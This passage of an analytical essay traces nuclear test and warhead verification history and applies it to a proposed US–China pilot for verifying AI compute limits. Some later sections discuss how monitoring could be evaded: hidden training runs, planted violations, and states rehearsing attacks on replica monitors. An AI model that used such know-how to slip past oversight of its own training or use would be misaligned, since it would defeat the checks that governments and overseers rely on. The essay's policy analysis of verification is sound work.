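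In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated the seismic yield of the Soviet explosion from formulas they had derived before the test. The close match supported their earlier conclusion that the Soviet Union had been observing the limit. It is weaker evidence that seismology is precise. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at the 68 per cent level, or about 1.6 at the 95 per cent level used for the other estimates, which is wider than the uncertainty claimed for CORRTEX. A single close match could also be luck.

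More evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Recordings from Norway covered four of the more recent tests, and all four matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The US government had the yields of the joint Soviet test and five others but refused to release them, even though the Soviet Union had given permission.

### What the experiment changed

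The two governments interpreted the results to suit what they already wanted. On the day of the Soviet explosion, a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive and urged the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. Supporters of a complete test ban considered the experiment a diversion. CORRTEX works only when the testing country announces an explosion and allows a cable beside it, so it cannot detect a secret test. A Pentagon official who had just left the administration wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this limitation as a virtue, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban.

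Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since both favoured such a ban and Paine worked for NRDC. But the former official's account supports their argument that the dispute over accuracy was partly about whether to stop testing, a question better measurements could not settle.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted an agreement, and in June 1990 they signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that settled the rules for verification. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol allowed both seismic monitoring and hydrodynamic measurement, the family of methods that includes CORRTEX, for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. Neither side had to give up its preferred method. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it came into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed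 it.

The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so American teams never used the protocol to measure a Soviet weapons test. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered the main result to be "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Those contacts lasted, and after the Soviet collapse some of the same people worked together to secure Russian nuclear material.

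### Rehearsing a worldwide network

A complete test ban needed a different kind of trial, because a secret test could happen anywhere. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to find out whether many countries could combine their seismic recordings. A single array could already send data across the Atlantic. NORSAR's *ARPANET* describes how the NORSAR array in Norway began transmitting to Virginia in 1970, at 2,400 bits per second. Getting dozens of governments to report on time and in the same format was harder.

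The group ran three large exercises. In 1984, 37 countries spent two months exchanging summary measurements, such as the arrival times and heights of waves, over the telecommunications network that weather services use. In 1991, 34 countries exchanged recordings of the waves themselves through data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The third exercise began in January 1995 and replaced the four centres with one in Virginia, which had grown out of the American seismic research that began under ARPA with Vela in 1959.

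Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in September 1996, while the third exercise was still running. The treaty specifies 50 primary seismic stations and an international data centre, which took over from the prototype in Virginia. A country can request an inspection of a particular event, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agree. The treaty sets no yearly quota of inspections, the subject of the old argument over three or seven.

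These exercises mostly tested organisation. The participants wanted the network to succeed, so the exercises gave little evidence about how it would perform against a state trying to deceive it. They did give negotiators a working system to write into the treaty. The treaty is still not in force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The network operates anyway, but no country can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

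### A warhead on a cruiser

Explosions can be measured from far away, but an agreement to limit or dismantle warheads would require inspectors to check individual weapons. On a flight back from Nevada, Cochran and Velikhov chose such checks as the subject of their next trial. The two countries were discussing limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, and someone at the Soviet Academy had told Velikhov that an instrument could detect a warhead on a ship from a mile away. Cochran knew this was impossible but saw a chance to make real measurements.

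In July 1989, off Yalta in the Black Sea, the Soviet navy let American scientists take radiation detectors aboard the cruiser *Slava*, which was carrying a nuclear-armed cruise missile. Soviet teams tested their own equipment, and three members of Congress observed. Cochran thinks the best of the six experiments was a Soviet one that used a helicopter flying alongside the ship to detect neutrons from the plutonium. This method could detect warheads but not necessarily count them. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so it is about 1,000 times weaker at a mile than at 50 metres, even before the air absorbs any.

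A sensitive American detector on top of the launch tube identified both uranium and plutonium from their gamma rays. At that distance, inspectors could tell that the missile was nuclear. But a detailed gamma-ray measurement can also reveal something about how a warhead is built, so an inspection based on it would need a way to protect the design.

No agreement to inspect ships followed. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced parallel pledges to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, with no verification.

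Cochran and the physicist Steve Fetter next tried to arrange joint checks on the dismantling of warheads. Ukraine had inherited thousands of Soviet weapons, and in the winter of 1991–92 Cochran and Fetter proposed a way to confirm that nuclear material had been removed from them without revealing their design. The general in charge of the Soviet warheads would not take part unless the US government did too. The US government refused because it did not want Russians near American warheads.

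### How an information barrier works

An information barrier puts the detector and its computer inside a sealed system that shows inspectors only an agreed answer. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The country that owns the weapon, the host, brings an object in a closed container.
2. A gamma-ray detector measures which forms of plutonium it contains, and a neutron detector helps estimate the mass.
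3. The computer compares the measurements with limits that both sides have agreed.
4. A green light comes on if the object passes every test, and a red light if it fails one.
5. The system erases the measurements.

If the agreed minimum is two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, a green light means that the container holds at least that much. Inspectors don't learn whether it holds three kilograms or five.

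The host fears that the box might store or transmit the secret measurements, while the inspectors fear that a hidden switch might turn on the green light. If the inspectors build the box, the host won't let it near a weapon until its own specialists have examined it. If the host builds it, the inspectors can't be sure what it measures. One solution is for the host to supply several identical boxes. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take another away to dismantle. They can also test the chosen box on unclassified samples that should turn on each light. But a box that has measured a real weapon usually can't leave the site, so the inspectors can't examine it afterwards.

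A green light also doesn't prove that the object is a warhead, because a lump of plutonium of the right type and mass would pass. An alternative is to compare the object with a stored measurement, or template, of a genuine warhead, but then inspectors have to be sure that the warhead used to make the template was genuine, and someone has to guard the template.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway work

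In September 1996 Mikhailov, by then Russia's minister of atomic energy, and two others launched the Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the IAEA. The three parties wanted to know whether the IAEA could monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even while its shape or composition was still secret. The technical teams chose the properties to measure and developed equipment with information barriers. American laboratories demonstrated a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, and Russian engineers later built their own prototype.

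The three parties ended the initiative in 2002. They had a workable method and a draft legal agreement, but neither country signed one with the IAEA. Both were offering surplus material voluntarily, so nothing obliged them to sign. Both also had new presidents with other priorities, and they had not settled how much material to submit, for how long or who would pay. The main arms treaties between them limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads. These treaties did not require either side to prove that it had dismantled a warhead, so verifying them did not require the equipment.

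In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another country was dismantling its own. An information barrier was essential because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries make nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to seek such help. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation in London, took part as an observer.

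In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norway and Britain swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and British specialists played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. This gave the British some experience of having their access restricted. The two countries held a second exercise in Britain in 2010. They also designed a simple information barrier, which used a gamma-ray detector to check for weapons-grade plutonium and a light to show the result.

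Joint design helped with trust, since each side knew what should be in the box, but the partners still needed a way to confirm that nobody had altered it between inspections. They also had to track the weapon between rooms with seals, cameras and guards, because a good measurement is useless if someone has swapped the container. The United States and Sweden later joined them for further exercises.

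This work did not lead to a treaty either. Norway had no warheads to give up, and Britain had not promised to let outsiders verify the dismantling of its own. The exercises could show that inspection was possible without revealing most secrets, but they could not make a nuclear-armed government accept the remaining risk. Without a proposed treaty, there was no agreed standard for how well the equipment had to work.

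### The tunnel explosion of September 2026

Governments are still testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site, as NNSA (2026) announced the same day. The experiment focused on decoupling, the muffling effect that Vela's researchers had measured in Mississippi 60 years earlier. Instruments recorded ground movement, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and samplers collected chemicals and radioactive tracers. Gas leaking from the ground could help identify a test whose seismic signal is too weak to be conclusive. Researchers will use the data to check computer models and refine detection software.

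The United States has accused China of carrying out a decoupled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. NNSA treats this as established, but *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the Chinese testing as alleged. The Nevada data may help American analysts recognise a muffled test, but they come from different rock and can't show what happened at Lop Nur. NNSA presented the experiment as a way to keep America ahead of its rivals and announced no foreign participants. Unlike Soviet scientists in 1988, Chinese scientists therefore have no measurements of their own to compare with the American results.

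## What a joint pilot between rival states could settle

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions that both governments knew about in advance. A joint AI pilot would be harder, because computation causes no tremor and one side might be hiding it. How much the organisers can learn from nuclear verification depends partly on which kind they copy.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of verification. In the first, the IAEA inspects a country's civilian nuclear programme to confirm that it is in fact civilian, and tries to detect in good time whether anyone has diverted enough material for a weapon. In the second, arms control, states agree on a limit and check each other's compliance. Those checks can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as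 with the network that monitors for nuclear tests.

A joint pilot belongs to arms control, unlike audited company accounts, which resemble the IAEA's work. A rival would learn nothing about military data centres from an inspectorate that only confirmed that civilian ones were civilian. But Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, so a first pilot would do well to stay in data centres.

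### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need a physical input that few can make. Undeclared plutonium is suspicious in itself, but 10,000 AI chips may just be running a bank's customer service. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The method worked because a banned missile was large and had no lawful use. Inspectors outside a chip factory could count the servers leaving it, but the buyers would decide later how to use them.

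The 1974 treaty's limit, set in kilotons, directly restricted the energy of an explosion, whereas a limit in FLOP is a proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep weakening the connection. If efficiency kept improving by 2.5 to 6 times a year, then after five years an unchanged limit would allow models that would have needed about 100 to 7,800 times as much compute when the agreement was signed. The 1974 treaty took much longer than that, 16 years, to come into force. An explosion is also a single event, while an operator can pause a training run, move it, or divide it among several companies, so the agreement would have to specify how to add up the pieces.

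To explain the secrecy problem, Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and biological weapons. A silo is fixed and fairly easy to recognise, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A large AI data centre is about as visible as a silo, but its use is about as ambiguous as a fermenter's. To check that a declared run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its compute and which buildings are used for national security work.

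The biggest difference may be time. Switching a chip to another job means loading different software and data, which should take minutes. A site with 100,000 H100s that stopped serving customers and started training could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the run produced a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, one 100-gigabit link could carry its weights out in a minute and a half. A country that exceeded the 150-kiloton limit once would have gained the data from one test, but a finished model can be copied and put to work immediately. A regime "provides information, not a warning", Daley writes, if it detects the run only after that point.

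A joint pilot should therefore time the whole process, from the start of a hidden job to a verdict that both sides accept. The delayed audits in Cankaya's design help deter cheating but would not let anyone respond within three days.

Daley still considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But reasoning models can gain abilities from extra compute during use, without a new training run, so the states would have to keep revising what they monitor.

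### Daley's three warnings

Daley's test case is a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size on covered chips. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. The agreement makes sense only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. If a lead could be decisive, the country in front would have no reason to join, even with better measuring instruments.

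Even if both want the agreement, Daley sees three difficulties:

- **Evidence of compliance can be useful to an enemy.** Access that reassures the inspecting state may also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis.
- **Better analysis improves spying as well as monitoring.** Suppose each side receives only a daily yes or no to the question of whether a run above the limit is in progress. After a year, the answers would reveal the start date and length of every large run. A rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and could keep everything to analyse later with better AI.
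- **Governments decide how much verification is adequate.** A large cavity really can muffle a nuclear explosion. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that suited a cheat and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how difficult the trick would be. The measurements did not dictate either standard.

Fear of spying, doubt about compliance and domestic opposition can reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access. By this reasoning, a better monitor could make agreement less likely.

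The argument is plausible, but the cycle is not inevitable. The Soviet Union let Americans lower cables beside a nuclear device at Semipalatinsk, and the two governments agreed on their verification rules less than two years later. Both wanted a treaty by then, a condition Daley assumes in the test case.

Daley's main technical remedy is "filterability". The instruments would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, so the inspected state wouldn't have to rely on inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't see. It could also check what the instruments had collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley says it is conjecture that this could work for a whole regime against a hostile state.

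### Preparing before an agreement is in sight

Panda and McKeon also expect politics to be the main obstacle, as it has been for nuclear weapons. They advise the AI field not to plan around the worst case, to take definitions and mechanics seriously, to do technical work even while an agreement looks unlikely, and to assemble technical advisers. They propose an expert verification exchange and think nuclear and AI specialists should talk to each other much more.

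The advice about worst cases is in tension with Cankaya's design, which assumes that a government conspires with every company in its country and employs the world's best hackers. That assumption is sensible for testing equipment, but it becomes harmful if a government refuses any agreement that such an opponent could conceivably evade, as in the argument about muffled explosions. Cankaya requires only that evasion be very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

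CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls the technology AI. The governments can use different names for the technology, but they need to agree on what "training run" means, including whether it covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

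Other work also supports starting early. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI treaties, recommends first building an incomplete system, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Harack and colleagues think early research can reduce both the cost of later agreements and the security concerns about them.

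*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum in November, makes a similar case. It recommends turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "This site ran no training last month" would qualify, unlike "AI should be developed responsibly." The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Embedded evaluators, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps seem to be examples of these, respectively.

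Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and involvement from public authorities and industry. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI, which may call for more ambitious agreements. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it does show interest in joint verification on both sides.

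### A first joint exercise

Daley wants joint testing to begin before governments settle into negotiating positions, and suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers, government agencies and independent scientists would test what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Each round would be short, so that the next could correct its mistakes. The table adds details that a first exercise would need and shows which entries are Daley's proposals and which are inferences.

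| Element | What it could involve | Proposed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One data centre in each country, or a public cluster in a third | Inferred from the exchange of test sites in 1988 |
| Known workloads | Inference and small training runs on a model with public weights and data | Inferred from what recomputation needs |
| Planted violation | A prohibited job that the host runs on days it keeps secret | Inferred, though Daley proposes attacks based on agreed threats |
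| Instruments | Taps and recomputation machines from both sides | Inferred from Cankaya's design |
| Leak test | Repeated queries, combined with data from elsewhere | Proposed by Daley |
| Speed | Time from the start of the job to a usable warning | Proposed by Daley |
| Report | Published conclusions and uncertainty ranges, with sensitive methods kept secret | Proposed by Daley; a single report signed by both sides is inferred |

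A neutral site would be easier to start with. Switzerland's Alps machine, for example, has already trained a model with public weights and data, so both delegations could recompute its work without seeing anything confidential. But a trial without confidential material would do little to test whether the instruments protect real secrets. Sites in the two countries would better test that, along with customs clearance, guards and how much access each government is prepared to give.

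Choosing a chip for the pilot is also difficult. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy, and that it needs a licence to do so. Amodo's test rack uses H200s, so the two countries could use matching equipment. But Bessent also says that China has ordered few of them while it tries to develop its own chips. A good result on H200s would not carry over to Huawei's processors. Cankaya's program for imitating a chip's rounding covers Nvidia GPUs, and someone would have to write and test an equivalent for Huawei's.

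The planted violation is the most important addition to the 1988 model. Neither country hid its explosion, so nobody learned whether the instruments could find a secret test. An AI pilot that measured only declared jobs would likewise not show whether its methods could find undeclared ones.

The host could choose the days for the prohibited job at random and give the other side a hash of the schedule before the exercise began. Once the inspectors had judged each day, the host would reveal the schedule, and the hash would prove that it hadn't changed. The host should add a long random number to the schedule before hashing it, because 30 yes-or-no days allow only about a billion schedules, and a single GPU could try them all within seconds.

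The exercise should also rehearse a dispute over an unexplained failure. Cankaya's procedure would require more disclosure at each stage, and a government that accepts this in principle may still refuse to open a particular server. It would be useful to discover that in a trial, when the disputed job is a harmless one that the organisers planted.

Both governments should decide which figures to publish before they know the results. In 1988 the White House praised CORRTEX on the day of the Soviet explosion, and the US government later refused to release the yield. Daley would give the sensitive parts of the assessment to a panel of experts who have security clearance or are trusted by both sides, and would require disclosed funding and independent replication. These measures would not help if either government distrusted the panel.

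After a successful pilot, both states would know that the tested equipment detects particular kinds of hidden jobs on particular chips, and that their experts reach the same verdict from the same records. The pilot would not reveal whether either state had an undeclared data centre, and they would still have to decide how much risk they could accept.

### How much checking is enough

Cankaya expects totals, such as a model's training compute or the share of a company's compute used for inference, to be too weak for the rules an agreement between rivals might contain. Developers might have to report models during training, get approval before using them even internally, and keep them from being used for purposes such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The hardest violation to catch would be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because the chips, the model and the amount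 of compute could all be as declared. Cankaya therefore wants a record that can identify every pass through a model.

The best reply is that governments can begin instead with a rule that suits the instruments they have, such as Daley's advance declaration of large runs. Chip inventories, power records and occasional inspections would give useful but imperfect evidence of compliance. A state that insisted on a system that could enforce any rule might have none in place when a crisis came.

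Each argument is right about a different kind of agreement. Company accounts may be precise enough for an agreement about the general pace of AI. But if one hidden model could decide the contest between two states, their agreement probably needs Cankaya's stricter standard.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for such technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of compute use, but not change anything. AI systems would help them search the records.

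Much of the necessary monitoring already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, confirm certain data centres only run inference, and make sure emergency shutdown switches work. According to the article, inspections would probably allow years to develop better equipment.

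One obvious problem with inspectors is that they would learn a great deal. Lawfare points out that people remember what they see, whereas both sides can design a computer program to keep only what the task requires and can examine every byte of it. AI Frontiers replies that companies' secrets are leaking anyway, since employees change jobs and state hackers can get into company networks.

That reply understates the difference between a leak and permission to read the code. Inspectors who read a rival's training code would learn methods that make their own country's chips more productive, including any chips it was hiding, whereas counting Soviet warheads did not help inspectors build better ones. Hidden chips are also a weakness of the proposal. AI Frontiers expects chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to expose secret projects, but Epoch AI could not trace the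 owners of 4.5 million existing chips.

Even so, AI Frontiers is right that governments could choose to give away trade secrets. One that seriously feared losing control of AI might prefer this to waiting several years for sealed recomputation facilities.

Shutting data centres down needs even less technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, want the United States and China to lead an agreement that limits the size of training runs and halts dangerous advances, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. If the equipment to monitor a site isn't ready, the states can cut its power. An inspector can confirm that the power is off without learning anything about the models inside.

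The main objection to shutdowns is that customers would lose services for as long as the site was closed, and each government would be under pressure to reopen early. Undeclared sites would also keep running throughout. Installing equipment at a site with 100,000 chips could take about three months even with all the parts ready, so a pilot that found a faster way to install it would make a shutdown easier to accept.

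A joint exercise could compare the human and technical approaches. The host would hide the same prohibited job from a team of inspectors with access to its logs and from a recomputation system. The organisers would record which found it first, then ask the inspectors to write down everything else they had learned about the host. A short list would greatly weaken the objection that inspections expose secrets, but if the list included the host's training methods, few governments would volunteer for inspections under an actual agreement.

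### Where the government talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has announced a plan to measure compute together. The talks grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted afterwards that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no similar statement. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

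Later that month the two governments formally established the dialogue, scheduled another exchange for November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

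On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extends the November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control that *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes.

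AsiaOne's account of the Shenzhen summit's results mentions neither compute verification nor the dialogue session due that month. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

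The planned exchange on testing models could lead to verification. A safety test is useful to the other country only if the model that passed is the one in use, which recomputation can check. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists, any of which could organise a trial. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests leaving less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings between experts. Those meetings may be the easiest place to start a trial, using public models on a neutral cluster.

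### Leaked secrets and convenient delays

Some officials will object that even a trial gives too much away. The argument for talks can feed that suspicion. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommend AI safety talks partly because they offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support in Washington, but it gives any Chinese official who reads it a good reason to keep American inspectors away from anything important.

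Public models, planted secrets and a neutral site would limit what either side could learn about the other's AI, but each side could still study the monitoring equipment. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could secretly practise attacks on replicas and use only the reliable attacks on the real system. A joint pilot would show the state what to replicate. The system therefore has to remain secure when its opponents know the design, and the two governments should want to find out whether it can before they depend on it.

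The other objection is that a pilot lets governments look busy while avoiding commitments. Some American officials valued CORRTEX because working on it delayed a complete test ban, and a president reluctant to add guardrails might like a long technical study for the same reason. A pilot could also give companies an excuse to oppose domestic rules until the international results came in.

This would be harder if the two states agreed in advance on an end date, what counts as success, and which decision the results will inform. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the nuclear test ban, which Daley thinks is too slow for AI. The results of a six-month exercise could go to a scheduled summit, where the two leaders would have to choose between a larger trial, a limited agreement, and dropping the idea.
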